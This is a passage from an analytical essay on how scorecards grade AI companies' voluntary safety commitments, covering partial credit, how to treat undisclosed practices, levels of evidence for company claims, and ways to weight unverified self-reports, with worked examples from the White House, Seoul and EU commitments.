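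Most scorecards would do best to start with small yes-or-no items, allow half credit on items that can't be split, and define in writing what "half" means. They should use all-or-nothing scoring only where an incomplete answer is useless. Whichever rule they use, they should include a short written status with the score.

### A company's own promises or a common standard

Company B scores 100% against its own promise and 25% against the full list. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Wang and colleagues did not have to choose between them for the White House commitments, because all 16 companies had signed essentially the same text. The choice matters when companies sign different parts or write their own promises.

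Grading a company against its own promises is the right way to find out whether it keeps its word. A company that signs a commitment and breaks it has misled the people who relied on it, unlike a company that never signed. Suppose Company C signs all four parts and keeps only one. It scores 25% against the full list, the same as Company B, although it broke three promises and Company B broke none. A government deciding whether to accept another voluntary pledge from these companies should care about that difference.

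Counting an unsigned part of a commitment as a failure can also be unfair, because a company may decline it for a legitimate reason or choose another way to reach the same goal. The EU expressly allows providers to show compliance without the code. Marking xAI as having failed on copyright because it did not sign that chapter would treat a permitted choice as a violation.

A company graded only on its own promises chooses how hard its test will be. Company B can protect its perfect score by never promising anything else. If it signs a second part and half-keeps it, its score falls from 100% to 75%, even though it is now doing more. A new promise raises the score only if the company keeps it more fully than its existing promises on average. A company can also improve its score by withdrawing a promise it has broken.

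A common standard removes that incentive. When Company B half-keeps a second part, its score against the full list rises from 25% to 37.5%. The standard also lets readers compare companies on the practices that affect them. People whose data a company collects have the same interest in knowing how it handles that data, whether or not it promised to tell them. Ranking Digital Rights follows this approach, basing its indicators on international human rights standards and aiming to make them "high but achievable." Its graders therefore have an outside basis for the indicators, and the companies do not set them.

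But scoring every company against the same standard holds some to commitments they never accepted, and sometimes to things that no company promised. The AI Safety Index, in its evidence on system prompts, quotes a measure from the safety chapter of the EU code under which signatories include the system prompt in a report on each model. It then records that Meta, DeepSeek and several others publish no system prompts. Meta declined to sign the code, and DeepSeek has taken no public position. OpenAI and Google signed it and also publish none, but the code's report goes to the regulator, so they may have provided the prompts there. The comparison is useful for judging public transparency, but it does not show that any of these companies broke a promise.

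Graders can report both results without much extra work. They need one figure for how much of the common list the company signed and another for how much of that it kept. If *n* is the number of parts in the full list, *m* the number the company signed and *k* the number it kept of those it signed, with half-kept parts counting as 0.5, then

*k*/*n* = (*m*/*n*) × (*k*/*m*).

A company's score against the full list is the share of the list it signed multiplied by the share of those commitments it kept. Company A signed 100% and kept 62.5%, for a score of 62.5%. Company B signed 25% and kept all of it, for 25%. Company C signed 100% and kept 25%, also for 25%. Publishing both shares shows why B and C have the same score. If a company signed nothing, the share kept is undefined and should appear as "no promise made," not as zero or 100%.

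The formula leaves out good practices that a company never promised. A scorecard on a common standard should credit these in a separate column so that they do not offset broken promises. It should mark parts that a company did not sign as "not signed" instead of "not kept." For xAI and the EU code, the entry could record that the company signed one of three chapters, that it must show compliance in the other two areas by other means, and that public evidence does not establish whether it has kept the chapter it signed.

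## Scoring a company that says nothing

A grader can give partial credit only when there is something to read. On many items, the grader finds nothing but still has to make an entry in the scorecard. In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when they found no relevant document and when they found one that did not prove enough, so the totals do not separate silence from weak evidence.

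A company may follow a practice without mentioning it, though the obvious explanation for silence is that it doesn't. Nvidia and Salesforce both offer customers services for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak something valuable. Neither clearly states that it runs such a programme for its own AI models, so both scored zero on that item, although a company that sells a security service may well use it too.

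Other companies may be unable to disclose information. Wang and colleagues note that a company may keep security practices private for security reasons, and may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with governments or other companies.

The search can also miss things because companies take down old pages and bury important documents several layers deep on their websites. The team's scripted query covered only what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, so it could miss a programme that a company described in 2021 and never mentioned again. The score sheet cites a few older documents, so the team's other searches caught some of what the script would have missed.

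A grader's rules about evidence can also make a company look silent. For OpenAI's insider threat programme, the score sheet reads "No evidence found." The same entry cites a 2024 news article by Rafieyan whose title ends "to Investigate its Own Employees." The team had excluded press reports, so the article could not earn OpenAI a point.

### The case of model-weight security

In the third White House commitment, companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights." Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues divided the promise into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can reach the weights. Scoring 16 companies on all three required 48 decisions.

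Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI passed the item on cybersecurity. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI passed the one on employee access, and only Anthropic passed the one on insider threats. The total is eight points out of 48, or 16.7% (17% in the abstract). The other 11 companies scored zero.

The body of one version of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, or 11 points out of 48. This is impossible by the paper's own counts, because if 11 companies scored zero and the other five earned at most two points each, the total cannot exceed ten. The figure is too high because the score sheet includes Palantir's three free points, although the text lists Palantir among the 11 companies with zero. Without Palantir, the average is 8 of 45, or 17.8%, so 17% is close to the right figure for points that companies earned with evidence.

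The 17% score for weight security is much harder to interpret. It shows that companies publicly demonstrated eight of the 48 practices, which is narrower than the abstract's claim of "systemically poor performance." Assuming those eight claims are accurate, the true rate could be anywhere from 16.7%, if silent companies do nothing, to 100%, if they all comply. Wang and colleagues cite a RAND study to argue that weight security remains a serious challenge for the industry, which makes 100% hard to believe but does not identify which of the 11 companies are weak.

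Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.3, the model that represented Meta in the study, so those weights no longer need protection from theft. The commitment still applies to models that Meta has not yet released, and a grader would need to ask about those separately.

Wang and colleagues defend scoring silence as zero by pointing out that the commitments were public and high-profile, and that the companies have said they support transparency. They accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but at least one company passed each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

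The main objection, as Wang and colleagues recognise, is that companies promised public reports under the sixth commitment but not under the third. A company could protect its weights exactly as promised and still score zero. Their defence is a good reason to publish a score for what companies have publicly shown, but not to call that score "performance". Readers will take a low mark for performance to mean that the company protects its models badly.

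### Ways to record silence

The choice of treatment can change the result for weight security from 17% to 100% without any change in the evidence.

| Treatment of silence | Result for model-weight security | What happens to a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | Gets the same mark as one that admits doing nothing |
| Not applicable | 8 of 8 (100%) | Pays no penalty and has no score |
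| "No information" label | 8 shown, 40 unknown | Has no mark until evidence appears |
| Range | 16.7% to 100% | Scores between 0% and 100% |
| Item left out of the scorecard | None | Is not affected |

Marking undisclosed items "not applicable" is the worst of these treatments, because it rewards companies for withholding bad news. Suppose a company shows that it limits access to its weights and admits that it has no insider threat programme. It scores one point out of two. If it deletes the admission, the second item no longer counts toward the total, and the company's score rises from 50% to 100%.

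The Future of Life Institute leaves weight security out of its AI Safety Index because companies rarely disclose it. The index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids guessing, but companies aren't penalized for protecting their weights poorly or rewarded for describing good protection.

Scoring a company with a range shows how much is unknown. If a company has shown *s* of *n* practices and nothing is known about *u* others, its true score lies between *s*/*n* and (*s* + *u*)/*n*. The width of the range, *u*/*n*, is the share of items with no information. For weight security across all 16 companies, that share is 40/48, or 83.3%. OpenAI's range runs from 66.7% to 100% and Stability AI's from 0% to 100%. Because the two ranges overlap, the evidence shows that OpenAI has published more about how it protects its weights, but not that it protects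 them better.

Ranges this wide are accurate but awkward to publish, and few readers will remember them. A scorecard can print the lower figure as the score, label it "publicly shown," and list the number of unknown items beside it. Whether readers should also treat the unknown items as probable failures depends on why companies stay silent.

### Why silence could be bad news

The economists Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost. They concluded that buyers should assume the worst of a seller that offers no proof.

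Suppose four companies protect their model weights to different standards, worth 80, 60, 40 and 20 points. Readers know these four values but not which company has which, and every company wants readers to rate it as highly as possible.

1. If all four stay silent, readers can only assume the average of 50 for each. The company with 80 does better by publishing its proof, so it does.
2. The three silent companies now have an average of 40. The company with 60 does better by publishing, so it does too.
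3. The last two have an average of 30, so the company with 40 also publishes.
4. Only the company with 20 is still silent, and readers can work out its score from its silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. Giving a silent company zero would be fair if unravelling worked perfectly among AI companies, because any company with something better to show would already have shown it. But unravelling depends on several conditions that often fail in this field.

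Disclosure can harm a company, for instance. Suppose each company that publishes loses the equivalent of 25 points, because details of its defences help attackers. The company with 80 still publishes, since the 55 points it keeps are better than the 50 that readers would otherwise assume. The company with 60 would keep only 35 by publishing, and readers already assume 40 for each of the three that remain, so it stays silent, as do the other two. Readers who assume the worst would give the company with 60 a score of 20, although its protection is better than average.

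A company may also be silent because it lacks the information. Dye (1985) showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that unravelling can stop when outsiders are unsure whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose publishing is free again, but each of the four companies has an even chance of never having measured its own security. Those that measured 80 or 60 publish. Those that measured 40 or 20 can stay silent, because readers can't distinguish them from companies with nothing to report. On average, two-thirds of the silent companies never measured, and their expected score is 50. The other third have an average score of 30. A reader's best estimate for a silent company is therefore about 43, lower than 50 but far above 20.

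This excuse is weaker for some safety items than for others. A company that never tested its model has no results to publish, but if the item is about testing, the lack of testing is the failure the grader is looking for. A company also surely knows whether it has an insider threat programme.

Unravelling also requires sceptical readers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a high one. Players revealed high numbers and tended to withhold low ones. In theory, a guesser who sees no number should guess 1, but guessers often guessed too high. Repeated feedback made them more sceptical.

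Scorecard readers rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them later what a silent company was doing. If they behave like the players in the experiment, they will be too generous to a company with a row of blank cells. This is a good reason to print the lower end of a range as the score, even though the true figure may be higher.

Forcing companies to disclose does not fully solve the problem. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same three researchers required players to report truthfully but let them choose how complex to make their reports. Players chose complex reports more than half the time, and guessers made systematic mistakes reading them. A company that has to answer a grader can likewise send a long, accurate document that is hard to use.

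Finally, Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that a company can stay silent but cannot get away with a false claim. Graders often cannot enforce this. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. In the example, the company with 20 points could announce that it has 80. Readers would then learn little from an announcement and could infer less from silence. A scorecard that gives zero for silence and full credit for an unsupported claim mostly rewards companies for making claims.

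These conditions vary from item to item, so a single rule for silence will not suit a whole scorecard. If the promise was to publish something, as in the sixth White House commitment, a company that publishes nothing has broken it and a zero is correct. Silence is also strong evidence that a company doesn't reward outsiders who find flaws, because it has every reason to advertise such a programme to the people it wants to respond. Wang and colleagues were surprised that eight companies scored zero on that commitment and that the average was only 34.4%. Weight security is different because disclosure has real drawbacks and the companies never promised it. Silence there should somewhat lower a reader's estimate of a company's security, but it is poor evidence that the company does nothing.

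### Companies that do not answer the grader

Graders can try to get unpublished information by asking companies for it. The Future of Life Institute emailed a 35-question survey to nine companies in April 2026, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. xAI had taken part before.

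A company may answer a survey question with a plain "no," which public documents rarely contain. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing its model. OpenAI replied that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. A grader can score these answers as zero with some confidence.

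Z.ai does not seem to have gained much by being candid. It received an F for risk assessment, as did Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which sent no answers. Its D for information sharing matched Alibaba's and xAI's. Each grade covers several indicators, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of one answer. But a company that compares these grades will see little reason to admit a weakness next time. Showing "company says no" and "no information" as separate entries would at least let readers see the difference.

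Ignoring the survey can also count against a company twice. The company loses credit for taking part, which is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and it loses a chance to provide evidence for other indicators. Meta, for example, keeps its full whistleblowing policy private but described it in detail in its survey answers. Similarly, companies that don't write their own reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index tend to score lower. A grader can avoid the double penalty by reporting participation separately and leaving it out of the grade.

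Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that participation by more than half of the companies "shows that they care." That may be true, but declining to answer does not show that a company doesn't care. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns, so a company may decline because it distrusts the grader. Mistral did not answer the survey, but it objected in a statement to Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts.

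Even the companies that answered left gaps. Anthropic and Meta named outside organisations that had tested their models, but neither answered the follow-up question about how independent those testers were. Z.ai and Google DeepMind said their whistleblowing policies had not changed since the previous year, which let them skip that whole part of the survey. Some blanks may come from the institute's rules. It planned to publish every response in full, asked companies not to include confidential information, and let them skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient. A short list of reasons for skipping a question, such as "confidential" or "unchanged," would make these blanks easier to score.

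The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, made a more open-ended request. On 18 December 2024, it began writing to companies that had signed the White House commitments, a 2024 accord on deceptive AI in elections, or both. It asked them to state what they had done, preferably commitment by commitment. It also listed the material it had already collected so that companies could point out what was missing. In its message to the security company Gen, it said it had found no reply to Senator Mark Warner's letter about the election accord.

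The Brennan Center asked for statements by "Monday, January 16th," which was a Thursday, and the chip designer Arm had to ask which date it meant. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, answered within hours, mostly by linking to an earlier update. Google replied one day late. Schrantz (2025) sent Amazon's statement on 28 January, after a colleague explained that unexpected absences were delaying it. A grader who enforced the deadline would have listed Google and Amazon as silent.

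When asked directly, the companies also left out some of what they had already published. On security, Schrantz described encryption and private network connections for Amazon's customers but did not mention model weights. Google addressed the commitment on weights by stating that it develops, trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, with support from central security teams. It then described an industry coalition but gave no details about insider threats or employee access. A grader who relied only on these replies would have missed two practices that Wang and colleagues had credited on the basis of public documents, Amazon's protection of weights and Google's limits on access to them.

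### Companies under other disclosure rules

Some companies are silent because a disclosure scheme was not designed for them. The AI Safety Index helpfully notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are based outside the G7, but it does not specify how reviewers should use this information. Meta, xAI and Mistral also made no G7 submission, but they have no such note because they are based in the United States and France, which are both members. A grader should check which countries the OECD accepts reports from, mark the item "not applicable" for companies that cannot take part, and record the other silent companies as having chosen not to.

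How much companies tell the public, and how much they tell regulators, also varies by legal system. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a short summary of Chinese laws and standards so that they do not judge Chinese companies by the American and European habit of publishing safety documents. In its survey answers, Z.ai reported a written policy of notifying a regulator, but not the public, if a model exceeds the company's threshold for unacceptable risk. A grader who looked only at public pages could easily conclude that Z.ai had no policy.

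The law helps explain a company's silence, but it does not show what the company does. Alibaba helped draft a binding Chinese standard that requires AI services to label the content they generate. A grader could record that the law requires Alibaba to label its output, but would need evidence from its products to give it credit for labeling. The same applies to a European company that sends its reports only to the EU AI Office.

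Mistral's complaint about open-source models raises a similar problem. Mistral told Axios that releasing its weights lets customers decide how to deploy a model and which safety controls to add. That is a reasonable case for marking an item on monitoring users "not applicable" when customers run the model on their own computers, but it does not explain silence about tests Mistral could run before releasing a model.

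Companies are hardest to compare when the evidence is bad news reported by outsiders. On whistleblowing, some of the institute's reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation there. Meta and Google DeepMind had disclosed more about their policies, but reviewers also had to consider complaints from the two companies' employees. A lack of reported complaints may mean that employees are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that few journalists are asking. A grader who cannot tell which should enter "no information" for both the company's record and its policy.

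## Recording the difference between a claim and a checked fact

When a company does answer, the grader must decide how much weight to give its claim. The Future of Life Institute writes in the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index that it "must assume official reports are truthful," and calls this a significant limitation. Yet the same edition concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, because their leaders' reassuring public statements do not match how the companies do business or what they want from legislators. An interview with a chief executive is looser than an official report, but the finding still gives readers a reason to question the assumption.

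Graders who cannot check a claim themselves can still rank how well the evidence supports it and publish that rank, or evidence level, beside each mark. Readers can then see which marks depend on a company's own statements.

### Six levels of evidence

The scale below runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. A bare assertion gives the reader nothing to check. An example is Google's reply to the British lawmakers, reported by Nolan, that it was fulfilling its public commitments.
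2. A published policy commits the company to a form of words. Meta's safety framework promises a "model spec," a document on how the company intends its models to behave. The Future of Life Institute had found no such document by June 2026, so the policy was evidence of a plan and not yet of a practice.
3. A specific detail is something that somebody could prove wrong. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had first deployed its safeguards for high biological and chemical risk with ChatGPT Agent, a product it launched on 17 July 2025. A former employee could contradict that, and so could a tester who found no safeguards in the product.
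4. Some claims are open to testing by outsiders. A company that releases the code and prompts behind an evaluation lets anyone repeat it, and Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had done so for its evaluation of risks.
5. An outside review is stronger evidence if the reviewer saw material that the public cannot, but the company may be able to edit the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. METR added that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone.
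6. An outside auditor with enough access, and with the freedom to publish, provides the strongest evidence. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose assessments for the leading developers that would last months and include internal documents and staff interviews. The auditor could still leave sensitive details out of the public version, but the company could not dictate the conclusions.

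At the fourth level, graders need to distinguish claims that outsiders could test from claims that outsiders have tested. IBM's result is still a self-report until someone runs its code, though falsifying it would be unusually risky. The scorecard should therefore record who checked a claim and the date they checked it. Outsiders can also test released models without the developer's help. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open models faring worst.

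The fifth level covers very different arrangements. In the Future of Life Institute's survey for its Winter 2025 index, OpenAI said that outside evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and that it has the final say on what its system cards report. Google DeepMind said that it publishes high-level summaries of outside findings and likewise has the final say. A report that the evaluator wrote and the company redacted is better evidence than a summary that the company wrote itself, so graders should also record who had the final say on the text.

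The ranking of the evidence levels also depends on the claim. Testing a released model can provide better evidence of how it behaves than a review that the company edited, but it cannot show whether staff followed the company's procedures before the release. An evidence level therefore applies to one claim, not to a whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company.

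Evidence also goes out of date. A company can add a tool or relax a filter after a test, which may change how the same model behaves. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Small changes made before release can matter too. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card's summary did not mention them. A grader who records only "tested before release" would leave out the fact that the model changed after testing.

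### What the main scorecards accept

The four main scorecards give full credit for quite different kinds of evidence.

| Scorecard | Least evidence that can earn full credit | Where the scorecard asks for more |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A specific disclosure, on most items | Items on reproducibility require code and prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | A statement in the company's own documents | The item on external red-teaming requires a description of what the outsiders did |
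| SaferAI ratings | A published policy in firm language | Nowhere, because the raters read only the safety frameworks |
| AI Safety Index | No fixed minimum; each panel member decides | Items on outside testing and outside review look for evidence of both |

None of these scorecards requires independent verification for full marks, except on items about outside checks. This is reasonable for an index of disclosure. Wan and colleagues ask whether a company discloses how it prevents theft of its model weights, and the company's own description is enough to answer that. Eight of their 13 companies earned the point. Citing this result as evidence that those eight protect their weights well replaces a checked fact about disclosure with an unchecked claim about security.

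The problem is more serious for the AI Safety Index, which aims to grade what companies do. Its panel receives survey answers, company documents, press reports and benchmark results together, and each expert decides how much weight to give them. Two experts could disagree about a company because one trusts its survey answers more, and readers would not see this in the published grade.

### The Seoul commitment in the Summer 2026 index

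The Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework and follow it has two parts that need different evidence. Anyone can look for a framework online, but most of what a company does to follow it happens out of public view.

Seven of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index had signed, and five of those had published a framework. For its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to choose the highest status that described them:

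- no framework published yet;
- published, with implementation in progress;
- published and substantially implemented, meaning that most of the framework's policies, processes or safeguards are fully in operation;
- published and fully implemented, meaning that all of them are.

The next table compares the companies' answers with the grading sheet the institute gave its expert panel. "None" in the last column means only that the sheet cites no outside evidence that the company follows its framework.

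| Company | Signed | Framework published | Company's survey answer on implementation | Status on the grading sheet | Independent confirmation cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented | None |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Fully implemented | In progress | None |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented | None |
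| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | In progress | In progress | None |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No survey reply | In progress | None |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No framework published yet | Not published | Nothing to confirm |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No survey reply | Not published | Nothing to confirm |
| Alibaba | No | – | No survey reply | Not signed | – |
| DeepSeek | No | – | No survey reply | Not signed | – |

Two entries do not match the survey. Google DeepMind answered that its framework was fully implemented, but the Future of Life Institute listed implementation as in progress. The institute gave xAI the same status, although xAI had not replied. It named no source for either entry. Its web page for the index invites corrections but carried no correction notice on 7 July 2026, so the reason for the mismatch is unknown. A careful reader should quote both versions of Google DeepMind's status.

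The published survey answers also contain at least one apparent error. One question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that it tested. The answer in OpenAI's column repeats Google DeepMind's word for word, including a reference to "3.1 Pro," a version of Google's Gemini. This is a good reason to consult the companies' original replies, which the institute links to, though it does not settle which of Google DeepMind's two statuses is right.

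A grader can catch some of these problems by showing companies their entries before publication. Wan and colleagues sent each company its scored report, and companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators, which raised the average score by 9.71 points. This step makes the record of companies' disclosures more accurate, but a company's correction is still a self-report.

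### What the survey answers are worth

Google DeepMind's answer is narrower than "fully implemented" suggests, because the company wrote that it had put in place everything required by "the policy and the risks we have detected." Safety frameworks generally call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of risk. A company that has detected no such risk could describe its framework as fully implemented while few of those safeguards exist. The claim that the company looked hard enough for the risks needs separate evidence. Google DeepMind supported its answer with links to its framework and to a model card, both of which it wrote.

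Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented." Companies that chose this option were asked to list what was missing and when they expected to finish. Neither listed anything, so both answers are assertions without specific details that a later grader could check. The grading sheet attributes Anthropic's status to its survey response, but it gives Meta's in nearly the same words with no attribution. A reader who saw only the sheet could mistake Meta's own description for a finding by the institute.

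OpenAI gave the same status in both editions, but its 2026 answer included nothing else. Its 2025 answer also gave the date of its current framework and the detail about safeguards in ChatGPT Agent. Its evidence level therefore fell from a specific detail to a bare assertion, and a score based only on the status would not show that change.

Other statuses changed between the two editions. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed xAI as "substantially implemented" because of xAI's survey answer. It described implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as "not clear" because Google DeepMind had left the question blank and Meta had not replied. Meta answered the 2026 survey, and the sheet now lists the status Meta chose for itself, citing no other evidence for the improvement.

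Z.ai's case shows how useful a simple check can be. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai each told the institute that they had published a framework. The institute found no public framework from Z.ai and noted this beside the company's claim on the grading sheet. In 2026, Z.ai answered that it had not yet published one. Nobody could have checked the claims about implementation by searching the web, so an equally large mistake in them would probably have stayed on the sheet.

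### How the question changes the ranking

The same evidence produces several different rankings of the nine companies.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Who signed? | Seven companies tie |
| Who published a framework? | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI tie |
| Who reports the most complete implementation? | Google DeepMind, then Anthropic and Meta, then OpenAI |
| Whom does the grading sheet place highest on implementation? | Anthropic and Meta, then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI |
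| Whose safety framework did the expert panel grade highest? | Anthropic (B-), OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C-), xAI (D) |
| For whom does the sheet cite outside confirmation of implementation? | Nobody |

Google DeepMind ranks first in the companies' self-reports but third in the panel's grades for safety frameworks. OpenAI reported the least progress of the four companies that had a framework and answered the question, yet the panel ranked it second. Its low self-report is poor evidence that it does less than the others, because a company with a demanding framework, or a strict idea of what counts as implemented, will report less progress than one with looser standards.

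The panel's experts judged the quality of the frameworks, so their grades do not measure compliance either. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- in this domain without having published a framework. The Future of Life Institute says these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

A newspaper could use this index to report truthfully that five of the seven signatories have published the framework they promised, and that Google DeepMind claims the most complete implementation. It could not use the index to report which company follows its framework most faithfully, because that would require outside confirmation, which the sheet lacks.

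### Putting the evidence into a score

Many scorecards need a final score, and graders can make it reflect the quality of the evidence in several ways. Suppose a grader gives each promise a mark from 0 to 1 for how fully the company kept it. The grader could multiply the marks for unverified claims by a fixed weight, cap them at a set level, or add bonus points for verification. The grader could also leave the marks unchanged and show the evidence in a second column.

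The table uses 0.5 as the weight, the cap and the bonus. The figure is only an illustration.

| Promise and evidence | Multiplier | Cap | Bonus | Two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full, verified | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Full; verified |
| Kept in full, unverified | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Full; claimed |
| Half-kept, verified | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Half; verified |
| Half-kept, unverified | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half; claimed |
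| Not kept, verified | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | None; verified |

With a multiplier or a cap, a company that claims to have kept its whole promise scores 0.5, and so does a company that an outsider found had kept half of its promise. The bonus gives both companies 1. A reader who sees only the number cannot tell whether to ask the company for proof or for better conduct. Changing the weight only moves this tie. With a weight of 0.7, an unverified claim to have kept the whole promise scores the same as verified evidence that the company kept 70% of it.

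#### Multipliers and caps

If nobody has verified any company's claims, a multiplier for unverified claims lowers every score but leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the grader scores the Seoul survey answers as 1 for full implementation, 0.75 for substantial and 0.5 for in progress. A multiplier of 0.5 then gives Google DeepMind 0.5, Anthropic and Meta 0.375, and OpenAI 0.25. The ranking still depends on the companies' own answers, and OpenAI could double its score by choosing "full implementation" in the next survey.

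A cap of 0.5 would give all four companies the same score, so none could gain by exaggerating. This makes the cap the better choice where verification is rare. But it also scores a company that admits its work is unfinished the same as one that claims to have finished, even though the admission is useful to readers.

A weight for unverified claims is easier to defend if the grader defines it as the share of those claims that would hold up when checked, and estimates that share by checking a random sample. The closest thing to such a sample in the Seoul case is four claims from 2025 about publishing a framework. Three held up, but four claims are far too few to set a weight. Claims about public documents are also probably more reliable than claims about internal practice, because companies know how easily anyone can check them. A single weight for all unverified claims would therefore be too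 low for some and too high for others.

#### Bonus points

With bonus points, an honest company without an auditor loses nothing, but false claims are not discouraged because an unverified claim still earns the full basic mark. A fixed bonus also rewards bad results. In the table, a company scores 0.5 if an outsider confirms that it broke its promise, the same as if it claims to have half-kept it. Brundage and colleagues explain that a level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is, and that an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

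A grader can make the verification bonus a percentage of the mark, so that a broken promise earns no bonus. The bonus then works as a multiplier. If verification doubles a company's mark and the maximum rises from 1 to 2, a full unverified claim earns half of the available points, as it would with a weight of 0.5. The percentages are the same, though companies may prefer to hear about a bonus than a penalty.

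Existing AI scorecards that score outside checks as separate items give something like a bonus for them. Wan and colleagues give one point to a company that evaluates its model's risks before release and publishes the results at release. They give separate points for naming the outside parties that evaluated the model and for releasing what others need to repeat the evaluation. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI named the parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Of these five, only Amazon did not earn the point for publishing its own results at release.

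Separate items let readers see which companies brought in outside evaluators, but the total score does not. A company also earns the point for naming an evaluator regardless of what the evaluator found. To reward verification, a scorecard should require the evaluator's published conclusions.

#### Two columns

A scorecard preserves the most information with two columns, one showing how fully the company kept the promise and the other showing the evidence level, with a date and the name of whoever checked. The main drawback is that two columns do not produce a ranking, and journalists may quote only the more striking column.

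A grader who needs numbers can publish two totals, one that counts only checked facts and another that accepts every claim as true. Suppose that publishing a framework and following it each count for half of the Seoul commitment, and that the survey answers keep their earlier values.

| Company | Counting only checked facts | Accepting the company's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 100% |
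| Anthropic | 50% | 87.5% |
| Meta | 50% | 87.5% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 75% |
| xAI | 50% | No claim in 2026 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | No claim in 2026 |

The five companies that published a framework have the same checked total and differ only in what they say about themselves. The checked total is safer for most readers to quote. An outside check would be most informative where the gap between the two totals is widest, which is at Google DeepMind.

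### When nobody can verify a claim

Discounting self-reports can be unfair to an honest company that cannot get its claims verified. If such a company follows its safety framework fully, a multiplier or a cap of 0.5 gives it the same score as a company that an auditor found to be following half of its framework. It cannot improve that score by behaving better. A discount could also favour large companies, because audits take a lot of staff time.

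The objection is strong for claims about implementation. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels, and the upper two aim to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026, they judged that neither of these was technically or organisationally feasible yet. The best practice at that time was to examine one system for a few weeks with limited access to internal information, which could not establish whether a whole company followed its framework. Several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI companies and could benefit from more auditing, which makes their account of auditing's limits more credible.

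But accepting every claim at face value is also unfair to honest companies. If one company spends money on safeguards and another only claims to have them, full credit for self-reports gives both the same score.

Companies can also improve their evidence without an auditor. Anthropic and Meta could have listed the parts of their frameworks that they had not yet put into practice, and xAI could have answered the survey. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google disclosed enough to earn the point on preventing theft of model weights, even though both had cited security as a reason for withholding information on other items. A specific disclosure is still a self-report, but employees, journalists and later graders can test it.

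Graders can also account for what kind of verification is possible. Before scoring, they could set the highest evidence level a company could realistically reach on each item, and apply a discount only to companies that fall short of it. Wan and colleagues treat missing information similarly, generally awarding the point if a developer discloses that it lacks the information and names the party that has it. A grader could likewise ask a company which outside checks it sought and why it did not obtain them.

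This rule would need some protection against abuse, because a company could refuse access to every auditor and then claim that none was available. The grader should apply the same ceiling to every company and record refusals separately. The ceiling should also rise as auditing improves, or companies will keep getting credit for an excuse that no longer holds.

The unfairness comes mostly from combining conduct and evidence in one number. A company loses no marks if the scorecard records its claim in one column and "no outside check available" in another. A full entry for Google DeepMind's Seoul commitment might be: "The company signed the commitment and published its framework, which anyone can read. In 2026, it reported full implementation of version 3.1; the Future of Life Institute listed implementation as in progress and cited no outside confirmation."

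## What outside checks of AI companies can confirm

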